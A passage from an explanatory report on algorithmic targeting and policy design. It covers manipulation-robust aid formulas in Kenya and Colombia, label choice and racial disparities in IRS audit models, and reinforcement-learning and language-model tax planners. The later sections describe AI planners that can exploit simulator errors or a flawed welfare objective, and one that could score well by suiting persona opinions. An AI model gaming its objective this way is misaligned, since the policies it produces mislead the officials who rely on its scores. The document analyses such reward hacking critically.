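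The direction of this result is convincing, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and tested them on people who were trying to earn money. But the model behind the robust rule predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise above its level in control weeks by about four times as much as it did. The researchers also had to assume how much hidden variation there was in people's ability to manipulate the rules. They first set this high enough to make the two rules differ noticeably, and largely kept that setting after checking it against the early results.

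For income alone, the published robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the ordinary one $3.68. But each figure is based on fewer than 100 weekly results and has a standard error of nearly 20 cents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Phone use was also a poor guide to income. It explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes, probably because the participants were fairly similar and the app had observed them only briefly. Paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1 per cent larger than that of the best formula when people used their phones as usual. The experiment provides good evidence about manipulation but little reason to choose aid recipients by their phone records.

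Togo used phone records to choose who got aid during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it had no full register of poor households. A team that included Blumenstock found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area would have, but more than a good register would. The comparison did not measure what would happen if people knew how their calls affected their payments.

The American Economic Association has posted a newer appendix to the Kenyan paper, which suggests that one of its journals has accepted the paper. In the appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) also examined whether officials could avoid the expense of an experiment by asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. The model predicted that estimates from such a survey would improve the income rule about four fifths as much as experimental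 estimates would, but would not improve the rule for predicting intelligence. Nobody has tested these predictions by paying people under the survey-based rules.

### Secrecy or publication

Keeping the formula secret worked quite well in Nairobi, because participants often guessed it wrong. People trying to look rich made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though these estimates were imprecise. Across all the formulas, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the formula was secret, compared with about 75 per cent when it was published.

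But the researchers took care that nobody who had seen the published rule for a type later faced the secret rule for that type. A government that runs a programme for years cannot do this, because applicants talk to each other and compare results. Lenders usually keep their formulas secret and retrain them repeatedly, but they may still lose heavily before they notice that someone has worked out the formula.

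The formula also has to be kept secret from the officials who process the answers. In Colombia, those officials received the pamphlet, and that was enough for the score to fail. Even without it, an official with access to the scoring program might have learned a good deal about the formula by entering different answers and comparing the scores.

A secret formula is also unfair to honest applicants. A wrongly rejected family cannot tell whether an interviewer made a mistake or the formula gave too much weight to their roof. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which is hard to reconcile with complete secrecy.

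The Kenyan results suggest that a government should usually prefer a robust rule even if it intends to keep the rule secret. The robust rule did about as well as the ordinary one while both were secret, and a leak would do much less damage. Publishing the robust rule would increase error by around a tenth but let people check decisions. In a large aid programme, that increase could leave many poor families without aid, so whether to publish depends on how long the rule would otherwise stay secret and how good the appeals system is.

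However, a published robust rule would probably not have saved SISBEN. The method helps most when some features are harder to change than others, because officials can then put more weight on the harder ones. A clerk who invents a whole interview can change every answer with almost no effort. Colombia needed to make inventing interviews harder, for example by processing the answers centrally, checking a sample of homes, or investigating any town that reported an implausible number of interviews in a day, such as 45,000.

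Using more features may make this kind of fraud worse, even though spreading the weight over several features reduces inflation in the simple model. The 2020 paper cites research by Niehaus and colleagues, who found that extra poverty indicators can worsen targeting when officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. An inspector at the front door can't check a machine-learning score based on hundreds of indicators the way they can check a rule based on five visible facts.

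### What a robust rule gives up

A robust rule puts less weight on informative features that people can easily change. In Nairobi, the robust rule's error in control weeks was only 2 per cent higher than the ordinary rule's, and for income the difference was about 1 cent.

The robust rule can lose much more accuracy if the most informative feature is also the easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case, with numbers chosen to make manipulation matter a great deal. On data no one had manipulated, the ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 and the robust rule 7.27. Once the simulated people responded, the ordinary rule's error rose to about 4,200, while the robust rule's fell slightly to 6.86. An official who expected people to respond would therefore choose the robust rule, but it would make her programme much less accurate if they did not.

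The loss falls unevenly on applicants. Suppose livestock is a good sign of wealth in some district, but families can easily move their animals to a cousin's farm before an interview. A robust rule will give livestock little weight. A family that has really lost its animals will then get less help than it should.

Manipulation can also help to identify who is poor, in which case a robust rule may put more weight on a feature that people can change. For example, if poor people have more time for a tedious task, their willingness to do it is a sign of need. But if better-off applicants are more skilled with technology, they will find manipulation easier, and this will favour the wrong people. In Nairobi the researchers used technical skill to estimate how the difficulty of manipulation varied between people, but officials will not always know whether poorer or better-off applicants find it easier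 in their own programme.

A robust rule can also be hard to keep. Once it has reduced manipulation, the features it gives little weight may look informative again, and an analyst who refits the formula to the new data may recommend giving them more. If officials follow that advice, people will again have a reason to manipulate those features. In their lecture slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik use government targeting as an example where the designer can commit to a flatter rule in advance. They contrast this with credit scoring in a competitive market, where lenders use whatever weights work best on the current data.

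## Choosing whom to audit: machine learning at the US tax authority

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than one return in 100 and uses computer models to help choose which ones. The scores in Colombia and Kenya became less accurate when people changed the information used to calculate them. But an audit model trained to predict the wrong thing can pick the wrong people even before anyone reacts to it.

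In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome that a model is trained to predict. An audit model's label might be whether a return contains an error, how many dollars of tax it underreports, or how much it wrongly claims in refundable credits. A credit is refundable if the government pays out any amount by which it exceeds the person's tax bill. The best-known refundable credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which in 2014 paid up to $6,143 to working families on low and middle incomes.

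### Three taxpayers and three labels

Ruth is a nurse who tends to round up her charitable donations. Carla claims credits for a nephew, who may not have lived with her for the required half of the year. Frank is a builder who may be hiding cash income, which would also make him look poor enough for the EITC. The table gives invented estimates for each.

| Taxpayer | Chance of an error | Tax underreported if there is one | Part of that from credits | Expected underreporting | Expected wrongly claimed credits |
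|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | $400 | $0 | $360 | $0 |
| Carla | 60% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Frank | 40% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $1,200 |

If the IRS can audit only one of them, a model that predicts errors would select Ruth, one that predicts dollars would select Frank, and one that predicts wrongly claimed credits would select Carla. Every estimate in the table could be exactly right, so a more accurate model would not resolve whom to audit. Predicting errors gives Ruth's $400 the same weight as Frank's $20,000. Predicting dollars leads the IRS to audit Frank, who has probably done nothing wrong, while predicting wrongly claimed credits ignores most of what he may owe.

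### From errors to dollars

Since the 1970s the IRS has scored returns by how likely they are to contain an error. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested what would happen if the IRS did this with modern methods. They had almost 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, so they knew how much tax each person had underreported. They trained models on three quarters of these records and used the rest to simulate auditing 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, the average rate in those years. They counted an error only if it exceeded $200.

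The simplest model, linear discriminant analysis, resembles the method the IRS has long used. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can pick up more complicated patterns.

| Model | Label | Revenue found | Audits that found no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Any error | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Any error | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
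| Random forest | Dollars underreported | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Perfect knowledge | Dollars underreported | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

The random forest was much better than the simple model at finding errors, but it raised half as much money. It selected almost only people on lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. Yet the random audits showed that high earners underreport more often, and by larger amounts. Black and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to predict on lower incomes, so a model that selects returns almost certain to contain errors will mostly select lower earners.

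When the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict dollar amounts, revenue more than tripled and audits moved up the income scale, roughly to where they would fall with perfect knowledge. But the number of fruitless audits rose from roughly 39,000 to 262,000, out of about 1.1 million a year.

The researchers also tried keeping the error label and adding standard fairness constraints, which push a model to treat income groups more equally. One constraint cut revenue from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. Changing the label improved fairness between income groups more than the constraints did, and it also raised revenue.

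### Credits and race

Several of the same researchers then studied race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

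Elzayn and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts a person with a 70 per cent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap. If 100 people each have a probability of 50 per cent, and everyone the IRS audits among them is Black, the method still assigns half of those audits to non-Black taxpayers. The other method fits a straight line between the probability and the audit rate, and compares the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 100 per cent. This overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer and the IRS audits them more for that reason. The true gap should then lie between the two results. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and confirmed that both errors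 ran in the expected direction.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower estimate is based on audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for everyone else. The gaps were similar in four other years between 2010 and 2018. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, which increases the chance of an audit, but that explains only part of the gap, because the ratio among claimants was still 2.9 to 4.4. Prejudiced officials are an unlikely cause, since computers select most claimants' returns automatically and have no information on race.

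To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate different ways of selecting claimants at the actual audit rate of 1.45 per cent.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
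| By predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the label from credits to total underreporting reversed the gap. The EITC claimants who underreport most are usually people like Frank, with hidden business income, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Mistakes like Carla's, about which children a person may claim, were more common among Black claimants. The rules may partly explain this, because someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

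The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the evidence about its objective is indirect. But public documents describe its main programme for EITC audits as a search for ineligible credit claims, and the simulation based on predicted credits came close to the real audit rates. The choice of label therefore probably explains much of the gap.

Wrongful claims explain only part of the racial gap in audit rates. If the IRS had known exactly who had wrongly claimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Some of the difference may come from prediction errors that affect Black taxpayers more often. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims for children, and the father's name is missing more often when the person claiming the child is Black. A father with a valid claim may therefore look suspicious.

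Elzayn and colleagues compare their finding with a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, who traced racial disparities in American health care to an algorithm that predicted spending on patients instead of their health. Spending was a poor proxy for need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones.

### What an audit costs

The IRS has a practical reason to prefer Carla's case to Frank's. It can ask Carla by post for proof of where her nephew lived. An EITC audit costs an average of $370 in staff time if the person has substantial business income and $23 otherwise. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that switching the label from credits to total underreporting would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent and increase examination costs nearly tenfold.

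The extra spending would still pay for itself, because the average audit in the simulation uncovered about $4,200 more underreported tax and cost roughly $310 more. But an agency with a fixed budget has to weigh other uses of the money. For the price of auditing Frank, it could write to 16 people like Carla and expect to recover $38,400 instead of $8,000.

Black and colleagues found the same problem when they limited spending to $125 million, their estimate of the average yearly cost of audits from 2010 to 2014. Choosing the audits with the highest return per dollar of cost put nearly all of them on people with low incomes, whichever label they used. If the IRS had ranked people by predicted dollars, ignored costs and stopped when the money ran out, it would have raised $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from ranking them by the chance of an error.

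These results probably make the cheap audits look better than they are. The only cost they count is examiners' time, and the IRS normally treats a failure to answer its letter as an admission that the claim was wrong. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75 per cent of EITC audits by post went against the taxpayer because the letter was not delivered or the reply was missing or insufficient. Some of those people were probably entitled to the money.

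Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, using the agency's internal accounts and enforcement records. They found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Their study is probably the better guide to how much a larger budget would raise, because it measured costs more fully.

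### People the IRS never audits

Audits also raise money from people who are never audited, because the risk of an audit discourages cheating. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 small shops and recovers $5 million, and 100,000 other shopkeepers hear about it and each pay $100 more in tax. The audits have raised $15 million, but the audit results used to train a model will include only the $5 million recovered directly.

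A weakness of the dollar label is that it could encourage people to underpay by small amounts. If the IRS audited only people like Frank, Ruth could safely round up her donations a little further. If 10 million people did the same and each paid $100 less, the government would lose $1 billion. Black and colleagues left this effect to later research, so their estimate of the revenue the dollar label would raise assumes that nobody responds to it. The IRS tries to limit such responses by keeping its criteria secret, since some entries on a tax return are very easy to manipulate.

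A model trained on past audits can also be wrong about where evasion occurs. Suppose the IRS has audited 1,000 restaurants and found that 300 cheated, but has never audited a landlord. A model trained on these records can learn which restaurants to audit but nothing about landlords, even if half of them cheat. Auditing a few landlords after tip-offs would not solve the problem, because reported landlords are more likely to have cheated than the rest.

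The IRS uses random audits to train one of the main scores by which it chooses ordinary audits, so that score does not depend on where officials looked before. Its National Research Program has selected about 15,000 returns a year by lottery within different groups of taxpayers, and examiners check them almost line by line. The IRS also uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay.

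Random audits reveal only the evasion that examiners can detect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had raised its estimate of tax underreported by individuals in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to allow for what examiners missed. Almost half of the final figure was therefore a statistical correction, and GAO reported that the IRS had not analysed why examiners missed that amount. Black and colleagues cite evidence that random audits understate evasion by people on high incomes, so a model trained on dollar amounts may still select too few of them for audit.

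### Collecting money and learning at the same time

Random audits are expensive and intrude on many honest people. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to choose one set of audits that would both raise money and measure the tax gap.

The Adaptive Bin Sampling method starts with a model's prediction of the amount underreported on each return. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins and gives the riskier bins a higher chance of selection. It then picks returns at random within each bin. The IRS can set how strongly the method favours risky returns, but every return has some chance of an audit.

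Because the IRS knows those chances, it can correct for having audited more risky returns. Suppose that 1,000 risky returns underreport by $2,000 each and 9,000 safe ones by $100 each, and that the IRS audits 100 from each group. The average in its sample is $1,050. But each risky return in the sample stands for 10 returns and each safe one for 90, so the corrected average is

(100 × 10 × $2,000 + 100 × 90 × $100) ÷ 10,000 = $290,

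which is the true figure.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on data from random audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, the method could select 600 returns out of more than 10,000, and the audit results became available a year late, as they often do at the IRS. The researchers repeated the test 20 times with different samples. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of underreporting, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across runs.

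| How the 600 audits are chosen | Tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| A tenth at random, the rest by highest prediction | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The new method found over three times as much tax as random audits and almost removed the bias, but its estimates varied a great deal. A more cautious setting reduced the spread to 24.5 per cent and found $1 million less. In any single run, the mixed strategy in the second row would usually have given an estimate closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer an unbiased method, partly because federal guidelines have called for one. An unbiased method also has a statistical advantage, because the spread should shrink as the IRS does more audits or averages several years, whereas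 a bias may persist.

Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions worked surprisingly well for finding money, and the differences in revenue between the first three strategies were small enough to be due to chance. But the model was choosing from a varied random sample, and its predictions were often wrong, so it kept selecting new kinds of return by accident. It might learn less if it could choose from every return in the country. The taxpayers in these old records also could not react to the new strategies. In practice, giving everyone some chance of an audit might preserve some of the deterrence that a narrower search would lose.

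### The IRS since 2023

In 2023 the IRS announced that it would study auditing more business issues by mail, according to Elzayn and colleagues. This could make it cheaper to focus on total underreporting. But a letter asking Frank for receipts would test the expenses he claims more easily than the cash he hides.

By 2024 the IRS was also testing AI to choose returns for its research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* warned that the IRS's controls over these models did not fully match key accountability practices. Mistakes in these models could be especially harmful, because the IRS relies on the research audits to train and check other models.

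The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed the models the IRS was using to choose which large companies, small businesses and self-employed people to audit. Accounting Today reported that the IRS had trained them on current tax returns instead of past audit results. This avoids copying old audit habits, but it also leaves confirmed cases of underreporting out of the training data. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models. This would improve them, provided the IRS includes results from random audits.

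GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in the first inventory in August 2022, though the IRS had overlooked some older ones at first. The uses ranged from summarising meetings to helping select audits, and 77 were still in development. For more than a quarter of the entries, the IRS did not explain how it would benefit. The inventory also left out several tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. GAO found that the IRS had no process for checking that its AI spending served the agency's goals, so officials may not notice when a model accurately predicts the wrong thing.

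The IRS is also losing the people it needs to act on the predictions. Its research and analytics group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and Money (2026) reported that the agency had lost nearly a third of its audit staff. If the remaining examiners have less time for complicated cases, the IRS may rely more on letters to people like Carla, whatever label it chooses. Earlier cuts fell hardest on audits of the rich. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15 per cent of the examiners who conducted audits by post and 25 to 40 per cent of those who met taxpayers in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8 per cent in 2010 to 2.2 per cent in 2016.

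## Tax schedules designed by reinforcement learning and language models

The taxpayers in the IRS's old audit records could not react to a new way of choosing audits. Since 2020 several groups of researchers have tried to overcome this problem for income tax by simulating taxpayers who do react. One program sets the tax rates, and others simulate taxpayers who change their work in response. The researchers can then judge a tax schedule by its results after the simulated taxpayers have adjusted to it.

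The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn the most. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020) and tried one of its tax schedules on human players. A second paper by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, also called *The AI Economist* (2021), tested it in more settings and against a stronger alternative.

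### Gathering, trading and building

The main version of the simulated world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers. They can move, collect wood and stone, sell them to each other, or use one unit of each to build a house. In the 2020 version, a house earned the least skilled worker about 11 coins and the most skilled about 22. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

A worker's total reward by any point in the run is

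(C^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the effort spent so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The 2021 version used an η of 0.23, which makes an extra coin worth 1.7 times as much to a worker with 100 coins as to one with 1,000. Building a house took ten times as much effort as walking one square.

Without being assigned jobs, workers with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build. A tax on the builders can therefore also affect the workers who sell to them.

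Another program, the planner, sets the tax rates at the start of each tax year. It chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. It has data on workers' earnings but not on their skills. The simulation then divides all the tax revenue equally among the workers.

### Equality times productivity

The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is

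1 − [N ÷ (N − 1)] × Gini,

where N is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all.

Suppose four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins. Their Gini index is 0.25, so equality is two thirds and the score is 667. If a tax raises equality to 0.8 but reduces the total to 900 coins, the score rises to 720, and the planner will choose the tax.

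This objective leaves out effort. A schedule that made everyone work twice as hard for 5 per cent more coins would score higher if equality stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues also tested an objective that counts effort, a sum of the workers' rewards with more weight on the poor. The choice of objective affected which conventional tax scored better. A simplified version of the US income tax often beat economist Emmanuel Saez's formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, but always scored lower on the weighted sum.

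### Training both sides at once

Workers learn from their rewards, which depend on the tax rates, and the planner learns from the workers' behaviour. If the planner tries very high rates early on, the workers may learn that working isn't worthwhile and stop, and the planner would then be learning about taxes only from workers who never work.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties gradually. They first trained the workers without taxes. In the 2021 version, the penalty for effort was small at first and then increased. When they introduced taxes, they capped every rate at 10 per cent and slowly raised the cap to 100 per cent.

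They also used entropy regularisation, a bonus for unpredictable choices, which kept the planner's early tax rates close to random, so the workers experienced many schedules before the planner began to favour any. In 2021 this second phase lasted a billion steps, or ten million simulated tax years.

### Results against the Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in a simpler economy, where a hundred workers each chose their hours once and did not trade. In such an economy, the Saez formula, a more general version of the formula for top tax rates, gives the best schedule. The planner found almost the same schedule, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training works, at least in an economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions.

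In the world of gathering and building, the planner did better than the formula.

| Version | Workers | Objective | Gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2021 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2021 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2021 | 4 | Weighted sum of rewards | 8% |
| 2021 | 10 | Weighted sum of rewards | 2% |

The gains were smaller with ten workers than with four. They were also smaller in 2021 than in 2020, perhaps partly because the comparison had become fairer. The formula needs an elasticity, and in 2020 the researchers estimated it from simulated incomes. In 2021 they tried many values and used the one that worked best.

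Compared with no tax, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47 per cent and reduced productivity by 11 per cent, so its score was about 31 per cent higher. The US schedule scored lower than both the planner and the Saez formula.

The planner's tax schedules had strange shapes. In a 2021 simulation with four workers, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above that range. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the simulation was too complex for them to explain these schedules intuitively.

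### Moving income between tax years

The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose a government taxes the first 100 coins of a year's income at 40 per cent and everything above that at 10 per cent. A builder who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 45 a year, or 90 in total. If she earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, she pays only 60. The most skilled workers learned by trial and error to alternate between years of high and low income.

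This was a real response because the workers moved the work itself. Moving it paid only when rates fell at higher incomes, as they did in parts of the planner's schedule and the Saez schedule. The workers did not do it under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

The planner still scored higher than the Saez formula. But workers could use the same tactic under both schedules, so the comparison does not show how much the tactic lowered the planner's score. The researchers could have measured this by taxing each worker's average income over the whole run and checking how much the planner's score rose.

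Still, the result counts in favour of the approach, because the simulated workers found a way to shift income that nobody had programmed. The British Treasury failed to foresee a similar response in 2009, known as forestalling, in which people took income early to avoid a tax rise.

### A trial with people

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues paid Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play a version of the game in groups of four. Each person received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. A game lasted five minutes, and each tax year within it lasted 30 seconds.

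The researchers chose one fixed schedule from those that had done well in the simulation. In tests with people, it did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It beat all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the poorest players.

The people produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income thresholds by three. Unlike the simulated workers, the people also blocked each other's access to materials and trapped each other in corners. They could not trade, because none of the trading screens the researchers tried was easy enough to use. The lack of trade matters most, because the 2021 paper attributes much of the planner's advantage over Saez to its handling of trade, which the trial therefore could not test.

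The researchers also discarded 14 of the 125 games because the players together earned fewer than 1,000 coins. They had seen lost connections and idle players in some games. But low output can also be a response to tax, so excluding only games with technical faults would have been safer.

### LLM Economist

In 2025 two teams replaced the trained workers with language models, hoping these would behave more like people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with a small model from the Llama family. Each worker had a persona, a short biography that a language model had written from statistics on the American population. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt higher taxes punished success, and another was a 45-year-old teacher who thought the wealthy should pay more.

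The researchers fitted a distribution to a 2023 census survey and drew each worker's earning power from it. At each step, the model received the worker's biography and recent history and output their weekly working hours, from 0 to 100.

The planner was also a language model. Its prompt included the best schedules so far and a summary of incomes and utilities, and it responded by changing the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The prompt encouraged it to try varied rates at first and settle on the best later. The researchers did not retrain the model, so it could improve only by using the past results in its prompt.

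In both of Karten and colleagues' main tests, a Saez schedule did better than the planner's, although their abstract claims that the planner improves on Saez. In the first test, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with the US schedule, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The researchers found the Saez schedules by adjusting the planner's solution, so the planner contributed to their results, but these tests do not show that it beats conventional theory.

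The 93 per cent gain should also be treated with caution, because workers in that test lost utility if they were dissatisfied with their taxes. The researchers set the penalty so that a small mismatch would halve a worker's utility. In a sample of the entrepreneur's reasoning, he was satisfied if he kept at least 65 per cent of his next dollar. By that standard, cutting his rate from 36 to 35 per cent would remove the whole penalty. A planner could therefore score well by setting taxes to suit the opinions a language model generates for entrepreneurs.

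### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten years in the lives of 50 households. One was that of Adam Mills, a 58-year-old newspaper deliverer in San Antonio. Each month, a language model read his expected pay, his savings, prices and tax rates, then chose how willing he was to work and what share of his money to spend. Every three months, it reviewed his earlier decisions.

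Wang and colleagues gave the planner every household's income and wealth, along with recent scores for equality and productivity, and asked it for the tax rates that would build the society it considered best. They did not give it a formula to maximise, but they judged the results by equality times productivity. On that measure, the planner did no better than the US and Saez schedules for the first 40 months, but did better than both after that.

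Untaxed households had the lowest productivity in this simulation, but the highest in the AI Economist. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues measured productivity by average wealth, which depends on saving as well as work. Unemployment in their simulation was also above 10 per cent without tax, compared with 2 to 5 per cent under the other systems. The two simulations give opposite results on whether taxes reduce output, so at least one of them would be a poor guide for a finance ministry.

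Neither team tested whether its simulated households responded to tax changes as real ones do. Karten and colleagues compared simulated incomes with census data, and Wang and colleagues compared tax systems with each other. The prompt for Adam Mills, a simulated taxpayer, included an instruction to pay attention to the tax rates because they might have changed. Real taxpayers receive no such instruction, and many do not know their marginal rate.

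A simulation can match a country's income statistics and still be wrong about how much a tax change will raise. Suppose that everyone in two simulated countries earns £50,000 under a 20 per cent tax, exactly as in the real statistics. In the first, people work the same hours whatever the tax. In the second, their hours rise and fall in proportion to the share of their pay that they keep. If the tax doubles to 40 per cent, the first government collects £20,000 a person. In the second country, people keep 60p of each pound instead of 80p, so their incomes fall by a quarter to £37,500 and the government collects £15,000 a person.

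### Does this answer the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues claimed in 2021 that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt along with the policy. This is partly right, since the planner does not rely on an equation from an earlier tax regime. In Sargent's football example, this would be like letting the teams practise with six downs before predicting when they will kick.

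But the workers can adapt only within the rules of the simulation. In the 2021 version, a worker has 50 possible actions: four directions to walk, 44 offers to buy or sell, building a house, and doing nothing. A worker cannot leave the country, lobby for a different tax, or hide income, because the simulation deducts the tax from her coins automatically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that the planner's ranking above other taxes depends on workers not responding in ways outside the modelled actions. Like a static costing, the simulation in effect assumes that any response it leaves out does not happen.

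The simulated workers also differ from real taxpayers in that they learn the new rates on the first day of the tax year, so they cannot respond before a change takes effect, as Britain's high earners did. They have also learned over millions of tax years, and a single neural network controls them all, so a trick that one worker discovers is soon available to the others. Their behaviour may be a reasonable guide to what people do after decades under a tax, but it is probably a poor guide to what they do in the first year.

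Researchers can add responses that a simulation leaves out. Karten and colleagues let workers vote for a new planner at the end of each tax year, and argued that this lessens the Lucas critique because the rules can change. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites a simulation by Lazebnik and Shami that combines language models with reinforcement learning to show how tax evasion emerges. The approach is also spreading to other settings, such as the tax game with several groups in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026).

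Someone has to think of a response to a tax before adding it to a simulation, and tax advisers are paid to find responses that the government missed. A simulation of European carmakers in 2007 would have let them build more efficient cars, but it probably wouldn't have let them tape over door seams to reduce drag in official tests.

### How a planner can exploit a simulator's errors

A missing response does more harm when a powerful program searches for the best policy. Suppose a finance ministry compares 1,000 equally good schedules, and its simulator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 per cent. The schedule with the highest score will look about 6.5 per cent better than it is. With a million schedules, the figure rises to almost 10 per cent. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional failure. The overestimate grows with the number of schedules compared, even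 though the simulator's accuracy stays the same.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but real errors are not. A simulator in which nobody can emigrate will overrate every schedule that taxes top earners heavily, so a planner will learn to favour those schedules because of the error. For a tax like California's, leaving out emigration could alone make the forecast badly wrong.

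The AI Economist's schedules depended heavily on the details of the simulated world. In some tests, water divided the map into a half with wood and stone and a half with only stone. When the two most skilled workers started in the richer half, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the poorer half, it did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that the method adapts well. But a government that mistook one world for the other would give the tax break to the wrong end of the income scale.

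A planner can also exploit a mistake in the objective. Karten and colleagues define welfare as the sum of each worker's utility divided by her pre-tax income, which is meant to give the poor more weight. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a utility of 50, so she adds 0.5 to the total. If a new tax leads her to earn 50 and her utility falls to 30, she adds 0.6. Measured welfare rises although she is worse off. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the reported results, so this planner probably did not exploit the mistake, but a stronger one might.

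One defence is to test each schedule in many simulators with different assumptions and choose one that does reasonably well in all of them. Like the robust rule in Kenya, such a schedule would score a little lower in any one simulator but be less likely to fail outside it.

### The limits that the researchers state

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were not ready for governments to use, and wanted future simulations to draw on real data. Their simulation had only a few workers, who were purely rational and did not care about each other. The researchers also warned that someone could manipulate a future, larger version to increase inequality and hide this behind the authority of an AI system.

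Karten and colleagues also acknowledged that their simulated workers' skills never changed, and that the simulation only approximated how age, job and other traits occur together, because they had matched each trait to the population separately. Welfare also depended on the language model used as the planner. After 5,000 steps, Llama reached 90 per cent of the highest welfare and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 98 per cent.

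### Conventional models leave things out too

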